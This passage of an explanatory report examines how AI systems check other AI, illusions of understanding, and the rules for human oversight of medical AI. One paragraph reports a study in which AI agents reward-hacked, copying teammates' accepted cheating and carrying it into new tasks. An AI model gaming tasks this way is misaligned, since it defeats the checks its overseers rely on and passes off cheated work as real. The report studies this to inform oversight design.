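| **All always follow one source** | 90% | 10% |

Partial copying halves the benefit of the extra checkers and makes it about 17 times as likely that all three will be wrong. This is dangerous because people are least likely to question a unanimous verdict.

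LLMs' errors can be even more correlated. In the partial-copying example, the correlation between any two checkers' errors is 0.25, while Kohli measured an average of 0.39 among nine LLM judges. If the checkers followed the source often enough to reach that correlation, the majority would be right about 92.3% of the time, so the second and third checkers together would add 2.3 percentage points instead of 7.2.

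Human checkers can also share a source of error. Three laboratories that buy mislabelled cells from the same supplier may all confirm a false result. It is therefore better to choose checks that would fail for different reasons, such as an experiment and a review by a scientist who hasn't seen the AI's answer, than to count how many checkers agree.

### Whether AI can check AI

AI systems can find mistakes that experts have missed. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to a day. The model got 49 final answers right. Several of these were first marked wrong because the human solutions contained errors. If the researchers had treated the answer key as final, they would have underestimated the model and left their own mistakes uncorrected.

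This was a favourable case, because the problems were well defined and physicists could recheck a disputed calculation. Many objections to a proof are also well defined and can be checked. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

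When an AI system reports an error, people can check whether the error is real, but they learn much less when it reports none. So AI can be very useful for finding problems, even if scientists shouldn't accept a result just because the system found no errors.

Checkers can also influence each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) based on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted. Rejecting the teammate's work did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

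These figures are only indirect evidence about AI reviewers, because they measure how often agents cheat, not whether they would report another agent for cheating. But they suggest that testing each agent alone isn't enough. A laboratory could give the reviewing agent the data and the final claim without the other agents' messages. It could also plant some false results, as researchers did in the trials with doctors.

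A Lean kernel doesn't have this weakness, because it applies fixed rules and learns nothing from other systems. Rubinstein used an AI tool, Claude Code, to run the checks on the Riemann proof. That was fairly safe because the proof checkers determined whether the proof passed, Rubinstein published the scripts, and other people got the same result.

### Certain before anyone understands it

Mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they are still working out why. Torres reports that Alpöge released only code because written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has since used several AI tools to draft a 265-page guide for readers. The guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 assumptions stated in classical terms, but does not fully prove any of them. The Lean code settles whether the hypothesis is true, but mathematicians also want ideas they can use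 on other problems.

People have verified proofs before without fully understanding them. In 2019, Peter Scholze, a leading German mathematician, finished a proof so complicated that he wasn't sure it was right. Quanta Magazine (2021) quotes him calling it "some very convoluted thing with many moving parts". He asked for help putting it into Lean. According to Lean (2026), Johan Commelin's team used Lean as a guide to verify and simplify the proof without fully understanding it. Checking the proof also made it easier to follow, and the shorter version of the Riemann proof may be a step toward the same result.

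But a computer-checked proof may add nothing to our understanding. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude produced a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Buzzard, who had led a project to formalize the theorem since 2024, compiled the code but said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) say they would welcome a careful effort to formalize all of mathematics in Lean, but warn that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage.

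### Illusions of understanding

A mathematician who knows she doesn't understand a proof can keep working on it. Someone who wrongly believes she understands has no reason to. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that AI could put many scientists in that position. They describe four roles that scientists imagine for AI: reading the literature, standing in for data or human participants, analysing large datasets, and judging papers. In each role, scientists may come to treat AI as a trusted colleague, which could lead to three illusions:

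- **Explanatory depth:** scientists think they understand something more deeply than they do.
- **Exploratory breadth:** they think they are considering every testable hypothesis, when they are considering only those that AI tools can test.
- **Objectivity:** they think AI has no point of view, or represents all of them, when it reflects its developers and training data.

Messeri and Crockett don't expect better models to remove these illusions, which come from how people respond to AI and not from its errors. More convincing AI could even make the illusions worse.

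There is still little direct evidence that scientists have the first illusion. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts an experiment by Rozenblit and Keil in which people felt they knew how zips and bicycles worked until they had to explain them. It also describes work by Chromik and colleagues, whose participants felt they understood an AI system after reading explanations of it but were bad at predicting its decisions. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 people, in which users overestimated how much time and effort AI saved them on simple tasks. Those studies show that people misjudge what AI does for them, but they aren't about understanding.

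A better test would have scientists study a new result with or without AI, rate their own understanding, and then predict what a related experiment would find. If those who used AI rated themselves higher but predicted no better, that would be good evidence for the illusion.

Some researchers already try to guard against the illusion of understanding. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), which AI wrote except for one section, cites Messeri and Crockett's warning about it. Its human authors inspected the theorem statements, experimental logs and claims of novelty themselves, and had the AI weaken or remove claims that lacked enough support. These precautions are sensible, but people under the illusion would also believe they had checked enough.

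### Whether AI narrows research

The illusion of breadth is easier to study, because researchers can measure which topics scientists write about. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, later published in *Nature*) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. A language model identified 310,957 of them (0.75%) as using AI. Compared with scientists who didn't use AI, those who did published about three times as many papers, received 4.84 times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years earlier.

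To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues converted papers into lists of numbers, much as Baumann and colleagues did with reviews, and compared how widely batches of papers that used AI and batches of other papers spread out. The papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range, and the difference appeared in more than 70% of subfields. AI use was also associated with 22% less engagement between scientists. The most likely reason for the narrowing is that AI works best where data is already plentiful, so scientists who use it gather around the same problems.

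Hao and colleagues found that AI papers are concentrated on a narrower range of topics than other papers. That doesn't establish their claim that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics science studies by 4.63%. Science as a whole could still cover as many topics as before, especially when fewer than one paper in 100 uses AI. It would narrow only if AI drew people away from other topics, which becomes more likely as more scientists use it. Most of the AI papers used older kinds of AI, and the results for LLMs are preliminary.

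*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research using AI was more novel and had more impact, especially when scientists adapted AI to their own field. Both findings could be right. If 100 chemists apply the same new method to problems with plenty of data, each paper may combine ideas in a new way while the 100 papers together address a narrow range of questions. Each chemist has good reason to choose a project that will earn citations, even if the field would benefit from more variety.

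### Models of knowledge collapse

This conflict between individual and collective interests also appears in economic models. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024), Peterson models a community whose members choose between traditional sources and cheaper AI, which tends to give them mainstream views and leave out unusual ones. In the standard version of the model, making AI 20% cheaper leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth. People can avoid this if they value unusual knowledge enough to pay for it.

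Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model how AI advice can erode shared knowledge. In their model, people who work out their own problems also add a little to what everyone knows. For example, a doctor who investigates a strange case may publish a report that helps others. If AI gives her a good answer, she has much less reason to investigate. If the AI is accurate enough and people readily cut back their efforts, shared knowledge can eventually disappear, although everyone gets good advice in the meantime. More accurate AI can therefore leave people in the model worse off.

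Hila, who has a similar worry about people's incentive to understand, argues that LLMs only pass on information whose basis people have already established. All these arguments depend heavily on the assumption that new knowledge comes from people. The Riemann proof is a clear counterexample, since AI helped establish something that nobody knew. If AI investigated the doctor's strange case and published what it found, shared knowledge could grow even while she did less. Someone would still have to examine the patients and run the trials, and people would have to understand enough of the results to notice when one was wrong.

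## Which rules require a human expert to decide, and do they work?

Many legal and professional rules rely on a human expert to notice when a medical AI system is wrong. The expert's job varies widely from rule to rule, and few of the rules require the expert to make the decision.

| | The human's job | Must a person decide each case? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 14** | Understand, monitor and, if necessary, override the system | No | Due to apply to medical devices from August 2028 |
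| **US guidance on decision-support software** | Review the basis of a recommendation | No, but software that allows this review may avoid regulation | In use, revised in January 2026 |
| **California's insurance law** | Judge whether care is medically necessary | Yes, before an insurer refuses, delays or changes care on that ground | In force since January 2025 |
| **Utah's prescription trial** | Review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs | Only at first | Announced in January 2026 |

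### What the European Union asks of overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires developers to design the systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. These include most AI medical devices, because an outside body has to assess them before they go on sale, as Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues explain in *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (2026). The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Another article requires hospitals to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

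Article 14 does not require a doctor to approve each diagnosis. It requires case-by-case approval only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Article 14 would allow a hospital to let an AI system read scans on its own while a radiologist monitored its results and could switch it off.

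The article mentions automation bias by name and requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Awareness seems a weak remedy, since Skitka's students and the doctors in Qazi's first trial followed wrong advice despite warnings or training. A stronger rule would require developers to plant errors in a system's output and report how many typical users catch.

Makers of medical devices don't have to comply yet. The deadline was August 2027 when Kourounis and colleagues published their paper in April 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. According to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and from 2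 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems. Models already on the market by then can stay on sale without meeting the new duties unless their design changes significantly. An old system could therefore be exempt from the oversight rules while a better replacement had to follow them.

The same regulation weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The European Union cites the burden on smaller companies as one reason. The change makes hospitals easier to run, but it also gives less reason to assume that the staff overseeing their AI are competent.

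Article 14 may never apply to medical devices directly. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving them to Section B of the AI Act's first annex. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a few articles apply to products listed there, and Article 14 isn't one of them. The Commission could still add AI requirements to the rules on devices, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. In *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), the campaign group Health Action International objected to a similar plan in the European Parliament, arguing that devices would keep the label "high-risk" without any meaningful duties.

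Device makers reasonably object to complying with two sets of rules, because existing device law already makes them show that a product is safe and reduce the risk of mistakes in using it. But that law has no equivalent of Article 14, so the move would remove a specific duty unless the Commission replaced it. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter*, which represents the industry's view, explains that the July law kept both sets of rules because national governments wanted them, and that the industry now hopes to change this through the reform of device law. The European Parliament's public health committee has since approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

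### The American test of whether a doctor can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which software to regulate partly by whether a health professional can review the basis for its recommendations. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on them. Under this law, an AI system that reads scans is a medical device however well it explains its results, but one that suggests treatments from written notes might avoid FDA review.

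According to the FDA's guidance on clinical decision support software, a developer who wants to pass the test should describe, in plain language, the software's data and methods, the patients it is meant for and the evidence that it works. The FDA has treated software for urgent decisions as failing the test, since a doctor in an emergency has no time to review this information. In January 2026 it relaxed the guidance for some software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. It doesn't intend to regulate such software as a device if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

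A developer can pass this test without showing that doctors review anything. In Qazi's first trial, doctors could check the AI's claims against the case file, but its errors still lowered their scores. The exemption also lets the prospect of a doctor's check replace an outside evaluation. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, Angus, Khera and colleagues' report on a 2025 summit held by the medical journal JAMA, mentions an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals adopted the alert before anyone had published an independent evaluation, and it turned out to miss many cases and raise many false alarms.

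Some exemption is sensible, because few people would want a full regulatory review of every program that reminds doctors about a drug interaction. But an AI system can explain its recommendation clearly and still be wrong. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* (Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different standard for tools that nobody can explain, which is whether professionals can justify relying on them, given their benefits and the patient's values. By this standard, a well-tested but opaque system could do better than an explainable one that nobody has tested. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues accept that explanations are still useful for finding errors and settling legal disputes.

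FDA review doesn't guarantee good evidence either. Most AI devices reach the American market after their manufacturers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing product, as Bennett, Wild and colleagues note in *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* (2026). This route doesn't require a study that follows new patients to test whether the device is safe and effective.

### Insurers' decisions in California

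California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120) comes closest to requiring that an expert decide. It covers health insurers that use AI or other software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make that determination, and must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law also bars insurers from using software that bases its determination solely on group data, and lets regulators inspect the software.

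Requiring a doctor to review an insurer's refusals of care has a better rationale than requiring a doctor to approve every diagnosis. An insurer saves money when it refuses care, so even a more accurate AI system might favor the insurer over the patient. A wrong refusal can also do more harm than a wrong approval. But the reviewing doctor often works for the insurer, which limits how independent the review can be.

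A reviewer's signature doesn't show that the reviewer considered the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022 using a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process. A reviewer who spent so little time could hardly meet California's requirements, but the patient would have no way of knowing how long the review took. Regulators could make the law easier to enforce by collecting data on how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they overrule the software.

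It is hard to tell whether such laws help, because the effect of AI on refusals is unknown. Many American doctors believe insurers' AI tools do widespread harm, but Angus and colleagues found no studies of whether the tools had changed refusal rates. A useful study would compare refusals, successful appeals and patients' health in California with those in similar states without such a law.

### Prescriptions without a doctor's approval in Utah

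Utah, by contrast, announced a trial in January 2026 in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The state can relax some of its rules for companies that test AI under agreed conditions. According to Politico, the trial covers about 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers, drugs for attention disorders and injections. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system could renew that class alone. The system refers uncertain cases to a doctor, and the company took out malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

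Prescription renewals are a sensible place to start, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets may be harmed by the delay. The danger is that something has changed since the first prescription. A patient may have developed kidney disease, for example, and not mention it because nobody has told her that it affects the drug.

The initial review can catch common faults but not rare ones. If doctors find no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include about 120 serious errors. The state therefore needs to keep checking renewals after the system begins to act alone.

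The company's main evidence before the trial came from urgent care rather than from renewing long-term prescriptions. In a 2025 study of 500 urgent care visits, its researchers reported that the AI's treatment plan agreed with the doctor's in 99.2% of cases, though the top diagnosis matched in only 81%. Agreement with a doctor doesn't prove that a plan is right. To judge the Utah system, researchers would have to compare its harmful renewals, unnecessary refusals and gaps in treatment with those of ordinary clinics, where a busy doctor may approve a renewal after a quick glance.

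### What professional bodies ask for

Medical societies mostly want a professional to make the final decision. In the European Society for Organ Transplantation's position paper, Kourounis and colleagues argue that AI should augment human expertise, not replace it. They want clinicians to use only tools with regulatory approval, understand the data behind them, and sometimes practise with AI switched off. They also recommend clear thresholds for action and a process for correcting or suspending a system whose performance declines. They cite research in which British transplant patients were generally open to AI but wary of letting it do high-stakes tasks unsupervised.

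The British Society of Echocardiography, whose members examine the heart with ultrasound, also leaves interpretation and the final decision to professionals. According to its position statement, by Bennett and colleagues, hospitals don't generally need to tell each patient about AI that takes routine measurements if clinicians fully oversee it, but they may need to tell patients more explicitly when AI influences their diagnosis or treatment.

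That distinction is useful, but having specialists review every measurement can make the results less consistent. Bennett and colleagues report that specialists' estimates of how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat can differ by up to 14%. AI can make these estimates more consistent, but some of the variation will return if every specialist adjusts the AI's figure to match her own impression. A specialist's review is easier to justify for blurred images, where AI needs more corrections.

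Both papers express expert consensus, and neither presents a trial showing that patients do better when a professional makes the final decision. Professional societies have an interest in keeping decisions with their members, and investors in AI have an incentive to move decisions away from them. Both papers also report that patients want human involvement, which is a separate reason for it even where it doesn't make care more accurate.

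The JAMA summit put less emphasis on the final decision. Angus and colleagues want developers, clinicians, patients and regulators to cooperate throughout a tool's life. They also call for better evaluation methods, a national system for collecting data on tools' effects, and incentives for hospitals to take part. They point out that most existing proposals call for monitoring whether a tool is safe and whether staff follow procedures, but not whether patients get better. A hospital could therefore meet such standards with a safe tool that didn't help patients.

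### Rules that assume abilities people lack

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that the policies assume people can recognise an algorithm's mistakes, although the evidence suggests they often can't. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer objections by pointing to the human who makes the final decision.

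Much of the medical evidence supports Green's first criticism, including the Nigerian study and Schlicker's experiment with heart sounds. But Green criticizes policies that assume oversight works, and he doesn't show that it always fails. People improve accuracy when they are better than the AI at a task, as in the bird experiment. His second criticism applies well to the FDA's exemption, under which software can avoid an outside evaluation if a doctor is able to review its advice.

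Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency adopted it. A hospital could follow the same principle by testing whether its doctors catch planted errors before it described their approval as a safeguard. If they caught few, the hospital would need a different safeguard or a different use for the system.

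Philosophers who defend human control also think that giving a person an override button isn't enough. In *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) use an account of control with two conditions. The whole arrangement of people and technology must respond to the reasons that matter to those involved, including patients. At least one person must also understand what the system can do and recognise her own responsibility for it. A doctor can't ensure this alone, because developers choose the data and managers decide whether she has to use the system. The account identifies more of the people who have control, but it doesn't specify how much each must have.

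Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, would give doctors a larger role by putting clinical judgement first and not forcing clinicians to use automation. They also want traceable, explainable outputs, openness with patients, and clinicians to keep their authority over decisions. Their main reason is that AI can't bear moral responsibility for a patient. They accept, though, that a doctor fails in her professional duty if she refuses a tool proven to reduce errors without a good reason. Their rules would protect her right to overrule a system but include no guidance on when doing so is wise.

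### Who gets the blame

People may blame a doctor for a result she had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared this problem to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that the human closest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company that made it.

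One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. The pilots made mistakes, but they suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised, because automation normally did that work. Blaming only the pilots leaves out the people who designed the automation and the training.

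A radiologist who has 30 seconds to approve each AI reading could be in a similar position. Her hospital chose the system and set her workload, but she signs the report. If responsibility were assigned according to control, the hospital would be responsible for an impossible workload, the developer for a hidden fault, and the radiologist for ignoring something she had the time and information to notice. Bennett and colleagues find no clear consensus on who should be liable when AI contributes to a harmful diagnosis or treatment.

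Liability can push doctors to follow AI. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to act as jurors in a case where a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. If an AI system had also missed it, 50% sided with the patient, compared with 73% if the AI had detected it. In a similar case about lung cancer, the figures were 64% and 79%. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to act on AI alarms that she believes are false, and some of her patients will then have unnecessary tests.

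The law may push doctors to ignore AI. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in JAMA in 2019 that because courts generally protect doctors who provide standard care, the safest course is to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. Doctors who did this would reject unusual advice even when it was better for the patient. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) found less of this pressure when they asked 2,000 American adults to judge such cases. Participants blamed doctors less for accepting AI advice to provide standard care, but rejecting unusual advice in favour of standard care didn't give similar protection. Real trials have expert witnesses and judges, so these results are only a rough guide to what courts would do.

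The balance may shift as the tools improve. Angus and colleagues expect that doctors and hospitals might one day be liable for failing to use AI. A new European Union directive on product liability, due to cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People harmed by defective AI will be able to seek compensation from its maker without proving negligence. They will still have to show that the software was defective, though courts can presume this in some technically difficult cases.

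### Licensing and monitoring the AI itself

If doctors often add little by approving each case, their time may be better spent checking the system as a whole. Angus and colleagues mention the idea of American states licensing AI systems as "digital physicians". A licensing body would test the system on unseen cases, define what it was allowed to do, and suspend it if its performance fell. The testing would catch general incompetence before patients were exposed to it, and monitoring could catch a later decline.

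In 2018, the FDA set a precedent for narrow tasks by authorising an AI system that checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor's interpretation. In a trial with 900 patients, it detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. An LLM that answers any medical question is harder to license, because an AI system may do very well on one task and badly on a similar one, whereas a doctor who passes her exams can usually be trusted with many tasks that they didn't cover.

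A licence would also have to apply to a particular version. Kourounis and colleagues write that current European rules are designed for AI whose performance is fixed at release, with a formal process for updates. A system that keeps learning from new patients doesn't fit those rules. Local monitoring also needs expertise. Angus and colleagues quote a former head of the FDA who doubted that any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use.

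### Audits against patient outcomes

An audit that compares the AI's decisions with what later happened to patients could catch errors that look reasonable in the records. In the Kenyan trial, for example, better records didn't clearly lead to healthier patients. An audit could also reveal harm to a particular group, such as older women, that an average might hide.

The audit needs a comparison, since patients' health may change for reasons unrelated to AI. One practical method is to introduce the system at clinics in random order and compare those that have it with those still waiting. Auditors would also have to record which version each clinic used and whether staff followed its advice. Small hospitals would need to pool their data to detect modest effects. Angus and colleagues suggest public money as an incentive, and note that a federal investment of $35 billion helped bring electronic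 records to more than 97% of American health systems within a decade.

Outcomes are known too late to protect the first patients. They are also a poor guide when harm takes years to appear, as with a missed early cancer, so auditing them can't replace faster checks.

### Random second readings

A hospital can find some errors sooner by having doctors reread a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answers. Suppose an AI system reads 20,000 scans a year. A doctor who spends 30 seconds approving each one needs about 167 hours. In the same time, she could spend ten minutes carefully reading each of 1,000 randomly chosen scans. These readings would be a much more independent check, and they would include scans the AI had not flagged.

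But the sample mainly measures errors and prevents few of them. If the AI makes a serious error on 100 of the 20,000 scans, about five of those will be in the sample. A doctor who recognises 60% of such errors will find three. If the AI's error rate doubled, she would find about six, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Hospitals that use the same system would have to combine their results to notice the change quickly.

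Second readings also need somebody to settle disagreements, preferably with a biopsy or another test, because the doctor may be wrong. Rereading only the cases where a doctor and the AI disagree would miss the errors they share. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite an estimate that when AI agrees with doctors, both are wrong in 5% to 30% of decisions, depending on how accurate each is. A random sample of cases would include some of these shared errors.

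### Incident reports

Incident reports can reveal rare errors that a sample would probably miss. If a system gives a dangerous dose to one patient in 100,000, each hospital may see it once and dismiss it as an accident. A national database would show the same error at ten hospitals, and the developer could then correct the system everywhere.

For error reporting to work, staff need to recognise that AI was involved and record its version and what it recommended. They also need some protection from punishment. In American aviation, a confidential reporting system run by NASA gives limited protection to people who report unintentional mistakes. Without similar protection, the doctor most likely to be blamed for an error has the strongest reason not to report it.

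The number of reports doesn't show how common a problem is. A hospital with many reports may have a bad system or unusually honest staff. Reports also rarely capture omissions, because people can't report a tumour they haven't noticed.

### A right to human review

A right to human review lets patients challenge decisions they have reason to think are wrong. It is most useful for decisions patients can see, such as an insurer's refusal to pay. European data protection law already gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them.

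Patients can use this right only if they know that AI was involved, receive the reasons in time and can manage the appeal while ill. Most don't appeal even ordinary refusals. KFF found that people with insurance from the US government's marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims in 2023. Insurers reversed 44% of the refusals that people appealed. Appealed cases are probably stronger than the rest, but some people who didn't appeal must have had cases they would have won.

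The reviewer needs enough time and the power to reverse the decision, and her pay shouldn't depend on how many refusals she upholds. For expensive or urgent care, regulators could make the review automatic, so that patients too ill to request it would still get it. A right of appeal does little for a patient whose AI reading was falsely reassuring, since she has no reason to challenge it.
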